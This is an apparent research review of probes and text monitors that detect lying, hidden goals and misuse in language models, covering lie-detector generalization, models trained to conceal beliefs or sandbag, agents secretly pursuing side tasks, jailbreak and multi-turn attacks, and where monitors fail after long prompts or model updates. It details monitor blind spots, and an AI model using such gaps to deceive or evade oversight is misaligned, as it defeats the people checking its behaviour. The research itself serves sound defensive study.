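Detectors that read text can fail in the same way. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including sycophancy, sandbagging and explanations that hid the real reason for an answer. They asked a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

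Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and say whether it contained a lie. On the kinds of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. When they trained on half of the kinds and tested on the other half, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not improve transfer to new kinds of lie.

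Detectors transferred when the new setting resembled the training setting on the surface. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on sandbagging in chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned the typical form of each setting, such as agreement in the sycophancy cases.

Qwen3-235B, a larger model, did much better with simple prompts and no training, scoring 0.98 to 0.99. Some of the transcripts contained explicit instructions to lie, which makes those cases easy for any detector that reads the whole text. Even so, the result suggests that the failure here came from the narrow training rather than from the use of text. Models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had.

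### Lies that contradict a verified belief

*Did you lie?* found that most existing models trained to deceive are weak tests of lie detectors because the models may not be lying. A model that learns to claim the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. It isn't lying in either case, so a detector that fails on it may have had no lie to detect.

The institute's researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals a belief that their answers deny. One of them believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should conceal this belief and replies that it has no information. The two versions based on the newer of two Qwen models acted on the hidden belief in 78 per cent of cases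 on average when given new questions to which it was relevant.

The table shows the median balanced accuracy of four detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
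|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Activations over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations at the reply to that question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Output probabilities for yes and no | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge model | Text, including the reasoning | – | 0.82 | – | – |

The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, but the first was close to chance at its threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds so that each probe would flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat answers. The second probe's higher balanced accuracy therefore seems to come from a threshold that transferred better.

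Training caused only part of the drop. When the researchers gave models without the fine-tuning the gender secret in a system prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, but the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. The first two seem to do poorly on this kind of secret however the model acquired it, while the "Did you lie?" probe apparently fails because of the fine-tuning.

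The judge's result is hard to compare with the others because the researchers kept only lies where the model's belief was visible in its reasoning, and only the judge read that reasoning. A model that also concealed its belief in its reasoning would be a harder test for the judge.

### A much larger training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a probe can transfer. Its dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, almost all off-policy for the models tested. It covers only statements the model believes to be false, so it leaves out omissions and misleading truths. In nearly every case, either the transcript or common knowledge shows that the statement is false.

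About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. Both the first answer and the reply may be honest or deceptive. The reply "No" is false after an accurate answer but honest after an inaccurate one. If the four combinations are about equally common, neither the first answer nor the final word alone predicts the label. The data therefore contain the kind of contrast that was missing when earlier probes confused truth with obedience.

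Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on this set. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers. The axial probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens together, and the EFC probe uses the mean and covariance of the activations across tokens. At test time, the researchers usually append a question about honesty, score two prefilled replies to it, and subtract one score from the other. This removes any bias that the conversation adds to both scores.

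The probes were tested on agents working on long computer tasks in two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some agents were also instructed to carry out a hidden task. Every step from the first hidden-task action onward counted as a positive case. Text monitors received the same transcript as the probes, but without the agent's reasoning or system prompt. On SHADE-Arena, the probes and all the text monitors scored every step. On BashArena, the probes and the agent's own model, acting as a monitor, scored every step, while the outside monitors scored only every fourth step and the last one to reduce cost.

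On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a Kimi K3 text monitor, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena for the best probe, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. Monitors with similar AUROCs can flag very different shares of steps, as the table shows for BashArena. It gives the share flagged at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, with the AUROC in brackets. All the figures are for the steps that the outside monitors scored.

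| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5, reading text | The agent's own model, reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% (0.980) | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% (0.972) | 51% (0.967) | 0% (0.866) |
| Kimi K3 | 92% (0.991) | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) |

The agents' instructions to misbehave were in their context when the probes read their activations, but the text monitors were not given those instructions. A probe might therefore have detected only the instruction. About 35 per cent of the negative steps for Qwen on SHADE-Arena came from agents that had the instruction but had not yet acted on it. A detector that recognised only the instruction would have an AUROC of about 0.83, so the probe must have learned more than that. The misbehaviour in this test was still instructed, and the earlier results on spontaneous lies are a reason for caution about applying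 the result to uninstructed misbehaviour.

The probes' lead also depends on which question is asked. For BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether the agent had acted "towards a hidden side task". With the more general question they used for SHADE-Arena, the probes' AUROCs on Qwen would have been 0.03 to 0.06 lower, and the best probe would have scored below Claude Haiku 5.5.

The best type of probe also varied by model. On SHADE-Arena, EFC flagged 65 per cent of Kimi K3's steps and the linear probes flagged 16 per cent. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, EFC flagged 29 per cent and the linear probes 46 per cent. One text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched EFC on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues set every threshold using the harmless steps of the test itself, so these figures do not show whether a threshold would still work on new agents.

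Increasing the training data from 39,000 examples to the full set raised the average AUROC for every combination of probe and large model, and the gain was statistically clear in 9 of the 12. Most gains were 0.01 or less, which can still matter at a strict threshold.

### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer certain customers toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having this goal. The denial is a lie from this model but true from a model without the goal. With the reasoning removed, the two transcripts look alike, so a text monitor that does not know which model wrote them has no basis for identifying the lie. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold taken from its training data, it flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

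The two models have different weights, and a probe can often detect that a model has been fine-tuned, whatever the model learned. A second comparison rules out this explanation by keeping the weights the same and changing one line of the system prompt. The Bird Labs model has its goal only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves like the original model for free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2 per cent of those to free users.

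However, this was the easiest of eight cases. The other seven models were versions of those in *Did you lie?*. For each one, the researchers compared false denials of its own goal with honest denials of other goals, appending the question "Did you respond truthfully?" to each denial. They also computed a self-report score, the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes" as the model's reply. This score is a behavioural signal and needs no training. It can still be useful when the model answers "Yes" every time, as long as "No" becomes slightly more likely after a lie.

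| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflecting requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flattering users who seem to work at Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promoting itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
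| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforming at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The last two columns are for a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, at which both signals caught a median of about 40 per cent of the lies. Their median AUROCs were both about 0.91. A developer who can see the model's output probabilities would therefore have lost little, on average, by not training a probe. But in the agent tests, the best probe beat the self-report score on every large model at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

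The maths model may not have believed that it had a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that in its reasoning it tends to write "I am trained to do" something, where other models write that they do it or know it. Putting an example of the model's bad maths in the previous turn raised the probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93. But another model, trained to answer questions about activations, scored 0.80 without that example, so the probe missed some information that was available. The probe failed more clearly on the two gender models, whose self-report scores of 0.96 and 0.97 show that the information was there in a form that each model's own output layer could use.

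Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two further tests in which the transcript does not reveal whether the model is lying. In one, a hint led a model to change an answer it had given ten times out of ten without the hint. At a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of honest answers, the axial probe caught 53 to 97 per cent of the lies on most models and flagged 0 to 7 per cent of honest answers. The threshold did not transfer to the two models with the fewest active parameters, on which the probe and EFC flagged 20 to 97 per cent of honest answers.

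The other test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. These scores exclude the 81 to 92 per cent of answers that a judge did not consider clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two questions, so a probe could have raised its score by recognising the topic.

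### Narrow training data or several kinds of signal

These studies may disagree because the training data was too narrow, so the probes learned a feature other than lying, or because models encode different lies differently and have no single internal signature of lying. The controlled experiments did not establish which of these explanations accounts for the probes' failures.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that probes trained directly on each of its ten datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. The information a probe needs is usually there, but these scores don't show whether the probes share a direction. Each could be using a different one, or an accidental feature of its own dataset.

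That study supports the second explanation in other ways. The researchers trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompts explained 71 per cent of the variation in performance, while the layer and the choice of facts each explained under 3 per cent. They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The prompt about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.70 on the factual questions where the generic probe had scored 0.37.

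In one of those questions, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson must say whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The generic probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies did not. The generic probe may have been reacting to the model's departure from the spokesperson role, much as the persona and compliance confounds would predict.

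Picking the best of 16 probes on the test data exaggerates the benefit. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent expected by chance. On artificial datasets where the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance, the probe for that kind beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8. The scores of many probes were strongly correlated, which suggests that the 16 kinds share a smaller number of signals.

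*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* gives some support to the first explanation. It trained probes on role-play by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and represented the activations by their top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most. An ordinary probe scored 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging. The paper then used labelled examples from each of these tasks to search for about 15 components to keep for that task. Probes that used only those components, with weights still fitted on role-play alone, scored 0.93 and 0.83 respectively.

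The role-play data therefore contained directions that transferred, but the language model described earlier, which had no target labels, could find only some of them. The search chose mostly different components for different tests, and only five were useful for more than one test, so the study is not evidence for a single signature of deception.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly found a direction that predicted deception, removed it and looked for another. It found about 20 in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger models. But a model can store the same information in many directions, so these counts don't establish how many kinds of lie it represents. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on one model family and one way of eliciting lies, then tested them on a different family and a different way of eliciting lies. The average AUROC was 0.82, which suggests that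 the signal is partly shared.

FIBS appears to support the first explanation, but the variety of its 28 families seems to have helped less than one might expect. Hollinsworth and colleagues also varied the number of families while holding the number of examples fixed. With 39,000 examples, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 examples, using several families instead of one raised it by at most about 0.05. This agrees with the findings of Hopkins and colleagues and of Moustafa and colleagues that mixing kinds of lie did not help.

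The contrast within each family is a more likely reason for the success. Most families already contain honest and dishonest replies to both honest and dishonest answers, so topic and wording would help a probe little even if it were trained on only one family. The follow-up question may also help. Bluffing, sandbagging and hiding a goal may be represented quite differently inside a model, but they all lead to the same kind of statement when the model has to say whether it was truthful.

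The type of probe also explains part of the difference. On the seven models shared with *Did you lie?*, without a follow-up question, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the earlier study's best probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The more complex probe therefore accounts for at least 0.09 of the gain, while the new data and the other differences between the studies account for at most about 0.11.

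The strong form of the second explanation, that every kind of lie needs its own direction, is hard to reconcile with the linear probes' results. On the hidden-goal denials, the averaged linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90, almost the same as the axial probe's 0.91. The researchers fitted new probe weights for each of the eight models, but always on the same FIBS transcripts. If the strong form were true, linear probes trained on those transcripts should not have worked on most of the eight secrets. It remains plausible that models share a signal for knowingly false statements but represent other forms of deception differently. FIBS was not designed to detect misleading silences or carefully chosen truths, so it provides no evidence about them.

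Some of the disagreement may have causes other than the probes. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a company spokesman may temporarily believe what the role requires, and that a model explaining its answer may have no access to the real cause. In those cases, the statement is labeled a lie even though the model has no contrary belief for a detector to find. The same limit applies to audits before deployment, where a probe that detects whether a model believes its own denial will not flag a model whose hidden goal becomes active only in circumstances the auditor never creates.

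## Monitors in service, longer conversations and replaced models

Google DeepMind uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues developed their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations of the user's input from a layer halfway through the model. They trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. Only 41 were multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages.

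Every test set differed from the training data. For ordinary traffic, the training prompts came from one Google product and the test prompts were coding requests from another. The researchers set thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding, together with some short attacks, so the thresholds could not be fitted to the test data. Other test sets differed much more from the training data. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of it program code, and the long attacks placed a short harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories.

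### Why averages fail on long prompts

Averaging a probe's scores over a whole prompt dilutes a brief signal. Suppose one token scores 10 and all the others score 0. The average is 1 over 10 tokens and 0.001 over 10,000. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the short prompt but not the long one, although both contain the same evidence.

On real prompts, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more than others, still missed 88 per cent of the long attacks.

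Taking the maximum instead of the average avoids the dilution, since the highest score is 10 in both prompts. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set off the alarm 1 per cent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would almost always do so. Two of the probes that took a maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44 and 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

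The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of ( Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j )

v_j is the score of token j, α_j is its learned weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens ending at t. The probe has ten such scorers. With equal weights, the result is 1 if one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, and 10 if all ten tokens score 10. The probe missed 3 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts.

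Training on long prompts also worked. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of long harmless prompts. But training it cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

### Error rates under each shift

The table compares three probes with text monitors built on three Gemini models. The first four rows give the share of harmless prompts flagged, and the other five give the share of attacks missed.

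| Test set | Linear probe, average | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% |
| Harmless: long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Harmless: multi-turn security talk | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% | 14.8% |
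| Attacks: short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| Attacks: long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% |
| Attacks: multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% |
| Attacks: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Attacks: rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% |

The language models had no training set for the inputs to differ from, but they also did worse when the inputs changed. Flash missed 9 per cent of short attacks and 21 per cent of such attacks after Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten them as stories. Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks. The selected probe did better than Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks, but worse on multi-turn attacks and stories.

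Kramár and colleagues also combined the errors into one error score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.0 per cent and the selected probe 2.6 per cent, a small difference given the wide margins of uncertainty.

Distribution shift also affected the selection of the probe. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation data. Another version often did much better on the test sets, but there was no way to identify it from the validation data. The choice of design mattered far more, as the gap between typical versions of the best and worst designs was over 13 times the typical gain from picking a starting point.

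### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade runs the probe on every prompt and uses a language model, which takes more compute, only when the probe is unsure. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold, and passes anything in between to the language model.

Deferring about 8 per cent of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though again with wide uncertainty. Deferring more than the best share made the results worse, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash's error at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all if the deferred prompts were of average length, so the lower figure must come from deferring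 fewer prompts or shorter ones. The probe adds almost nothing to the cost, since running it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model.

A cascade can correct a probe's mistakes only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. If averaging shrinks a long attack's score to almost zero, the prompt can fall below the lower threshold and never reach the language model.

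Multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks remained unsolved problems. The selected probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of the stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. These error rates come from test sets, so they do not measure how the probes perform on Gemini's live traffic.

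### Results from live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's measurements, on live traffic, of a cascade that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer at every token while the model writes its reply. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd token doesn't raise the alarm. In service they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

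The smoothing apparently has to be part of training. Kramár and colleagues tested an earlier Anthropic design that applied the running average only after training and took its maximum. It missed 2 per cent of long attacks, but flagged 14 per cent of long harmless prompts and 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges by professional attackers whose attempts were not in the training data. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, only slightly more than with a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did. The test cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it provides no evidence about very long ones.

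The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than either alone. The final system therefore runs the probe on all traffic, sends suspicious exchanges to the text classifier and combines the two scores. Anthropic ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores live conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. These rates do not measure how many real attacks the system missed.

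Text classifiers also refuse a different share of conversations when the traffic changes, even at the same threshold. Anthropic had set two earlier text-only systems to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. On live traffic they refused 0.073 and 0.038 per cent. A developer could not have known from WildChat alone that the shift would reduce refusals.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the final system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate for any of its systems. But one discovery is weak evidence of an improvement, because at the rate for the previous cascade, which had no probe, the same number of attempts would have produced about 1.7.

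### Long agent sessions

An agent that writes code or runs commands can work for hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a monitor has to detect harm wherever it appears. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for this purpose at Reflection AI, on the company's Beam model. The probe updates a small running state at every token instead of averaging, so its score can depend on earlier messages. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from sessions with a median length of 18,600 tokens.

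With a threshold set to flag 5 per cent of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93 per cent of harmful passages in similar test sessions. A Kimi K3 text monitor detected 73 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the probe was trained on labels made under the same policy as the test labels, while Kimi K3 only received that policy as instructions.

Alfano and colleagues then kept the thresholds fixed and changed the data. One new test used 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The other used isolated questions about cybersecurity, 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless. These are the results for thresholds that flag 1 per cent of harmless validation sessions:

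| Monitor | Harmless coding sessions flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmful security questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 0.09% | 2.0% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, reading text | 0.00% | 0.27% | 62% |
| Kimi K3, reading text | 0.00% | 0.13% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reading text | 0.00% | 0.13% | 53% |

At the same setting, the probe's false-positive rate was about 20 times higher on security questions than on coding sessions. The text monitors caught fewer harmful questions than the probe but raised far fewer false alarms, and at low false-positive rates they ranked these questions better. The coding results are harder to compare because the text monitors classified each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token.

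Every monitor got worse as more text preceded the passage it had to judge. The probe was the most accurate at every length. Alfano and colleagues do not attribute the decline to length alone, because longer sessions also differed in content. Only 29 of the sessions had passages with more than 128,000 tokens before them.

They also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.3 to 0.6 per cent. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so the result is weak evidence about attackers that adapt to it. Even without that feedback, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may also be a problem for their own agent-monitoring probes in realistic deployments.

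### When the weights change

Developers regularly update a model after training a probe on it, so the probe's input activations may differ from those it was trained on, even when the prompts stay the same.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four tasks at six layers in two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the same models. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

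Quantisation did little harm, lowering the median AUROC by less than 0.01, and no probe dropped below 0.70. Fine-tuning reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven below 0.70.

The damage depended heavily on what the probe was for. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36 per cent for those that detect harmful requests, and only 8 per cent for those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC also understated the loss at strict thresholds. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median fall in AUROC was 0.014, but the share of these situations caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

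The information usually survived the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. He could also repair the old probes without labels, by fitting a linear map A from the new activations to the old ones on the same prompts. The repaired probe computes

score = w · (A h_new) + b

where w and b are the old probe's weights and constant. By Duan's criterion, this repaired all 111 of the cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level. The method requires activations from the old model, so an operator should save some before retiring it.

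Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found faster decay in much smaller models. Within 1,500 steps of continued training, probe performance fell nearly to chance, and a similar conversion restored it in all nine cases tested. A conversion that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of the loss, so the rest of the change must have stretched or skewed them. Training a model against a probe can also break the probe's link to behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe stopped flagging harmful outputs after such training.

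### Distilled and chat-tuned successors

Larger changes to a model do not always do more damage to a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which are models not yet trained as assistants. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model, made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek produced with its R1 reasoning model.

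The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. When Tsatsos tested them on types of prompt left out of training, moving to a successor model changed the AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If nothing else changes, the probe keeps a share of the separation between the classes equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 82 per cent at 35 degrees. For two groups of normally distributed scores with equal spread, that would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.875. The probes on the distilled models kept more of the separation, 88 to 98 per cent, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. Directions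 unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so a large angle is a poor warning sign.

These results look much better than Duan's, but the two studies agree where they overlap. Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest, and their median loss was only 0.005. The safest interpretation is that a direction for unsafe requests tends to remain usable after fine-tuning, while directions for finer distinctions, such as whether a prompt contains personal information, may not.

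Whether the probes were worth reusing also depends on how much they outperformed a simpler method. Tsatsos compared them with a text classifier that counted short sequences of characters and was trained on the same prompts. On XSTest, the base-model probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes lost more than the text classifier did, so part of their advantage was specific to XSTest.

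The main problem was benign prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these prompts in OR-Bench, compared with at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the rate rose to between 38 and 68 per cent, although the AUROC had barely changed. Choosing the threshold on XSTest did not solve the problem, because a threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts there caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An operator who moves a probe to a successor model may be able to keep the probe's weights, but should expect to set a new threshold.

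### Moving a probe between unrelated models

A base model and its successors have the same layers and activation size, but unrelated models may differ in both, so a probe from one may not fit the other. Relative representations avoid this problem because they describe each activation by its similarity to the model's activations on a fixed set of prompts, called anchors.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used 300 anchors for most tasks. They join a prompt's activations from all layers into one long vector h, do the same for each anchor, and compute the angles between them:

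r(h) = [angle(h, a₁), angle(h, a₂), …, angle(h, a₃₀₀)]

where angle(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ). The result has 300 numbers whatever the size of the model, and each number refers to the same anchor prompt in every model. A probe trained on these numbers in one model can therefore run on another. The only preparation is to run the new model on the anchors, which need no labels.

Another advantage of angles is that rotation doesn't change them, as an example in two dimensions shows. Let the anchors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the activation be (1, 1), at 45 degrees to both. If another model rotates everything by 30 degrees, the activation's first entry falls from 1 to 0.37, which would mislead a probe that read it, but both angles are still 45 degrees. If the other model instead triples the first entry of every vector, the angles become about 18 and 72 degrees. Stretching therefore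 can change relative representations, and Dingeto's results suggest that real changes to a model involve both rotation and stretching.

Bakker and Louizos tested the method on six models for trivia and safety and on four for maths. They chose the probe to carry over by how well it worked on the other models, without using labels from the new one. The AUROCs were:

| Task | Ordinary probe trained on the same model | Anchored probe trained on the same model | Anchored probe from another model |
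|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU, four choices | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.943 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA, two choices | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

For comparison, ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations happen to be the same size, performed at chance.

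The trivia results may be less impressive than they look, because the probes could be detecting which option the model is about to choose rather than which one is correct. The probes transferred best to models that answered well, and on TruthfulQA they were close to chance on the least accurate model, although a probe trained on that model worked. A probe that detected only the model's choice would show the same pattern, because an accurate model usually chooses the correct option. Predicting the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98.

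The maths results are harder to explain this way, and they also held up when the data changed. A probe trained on one model's solutions to competition problems scored 0.705 on another model's solutions to GSM8K word problems. An ordinary probe tested on its own model, with only the dataset changed, scored 0.630. Safety probes were less reliable when both the model and the dataset changed, scoring 0.651 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.796 in the other direction.

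Some transfers failed outright. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the maths probe trained on other models scored 0.524, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785. The information was present, but the rule learned on other models did not apply to it. Transfer to the same model worked on trivia, so success on one task did not guarantee success on another. Bakker and Louizos leave predicting such failures to future work. Until that is possible, an operator needs labelled examples from the new model to know whether a transferred probe works.
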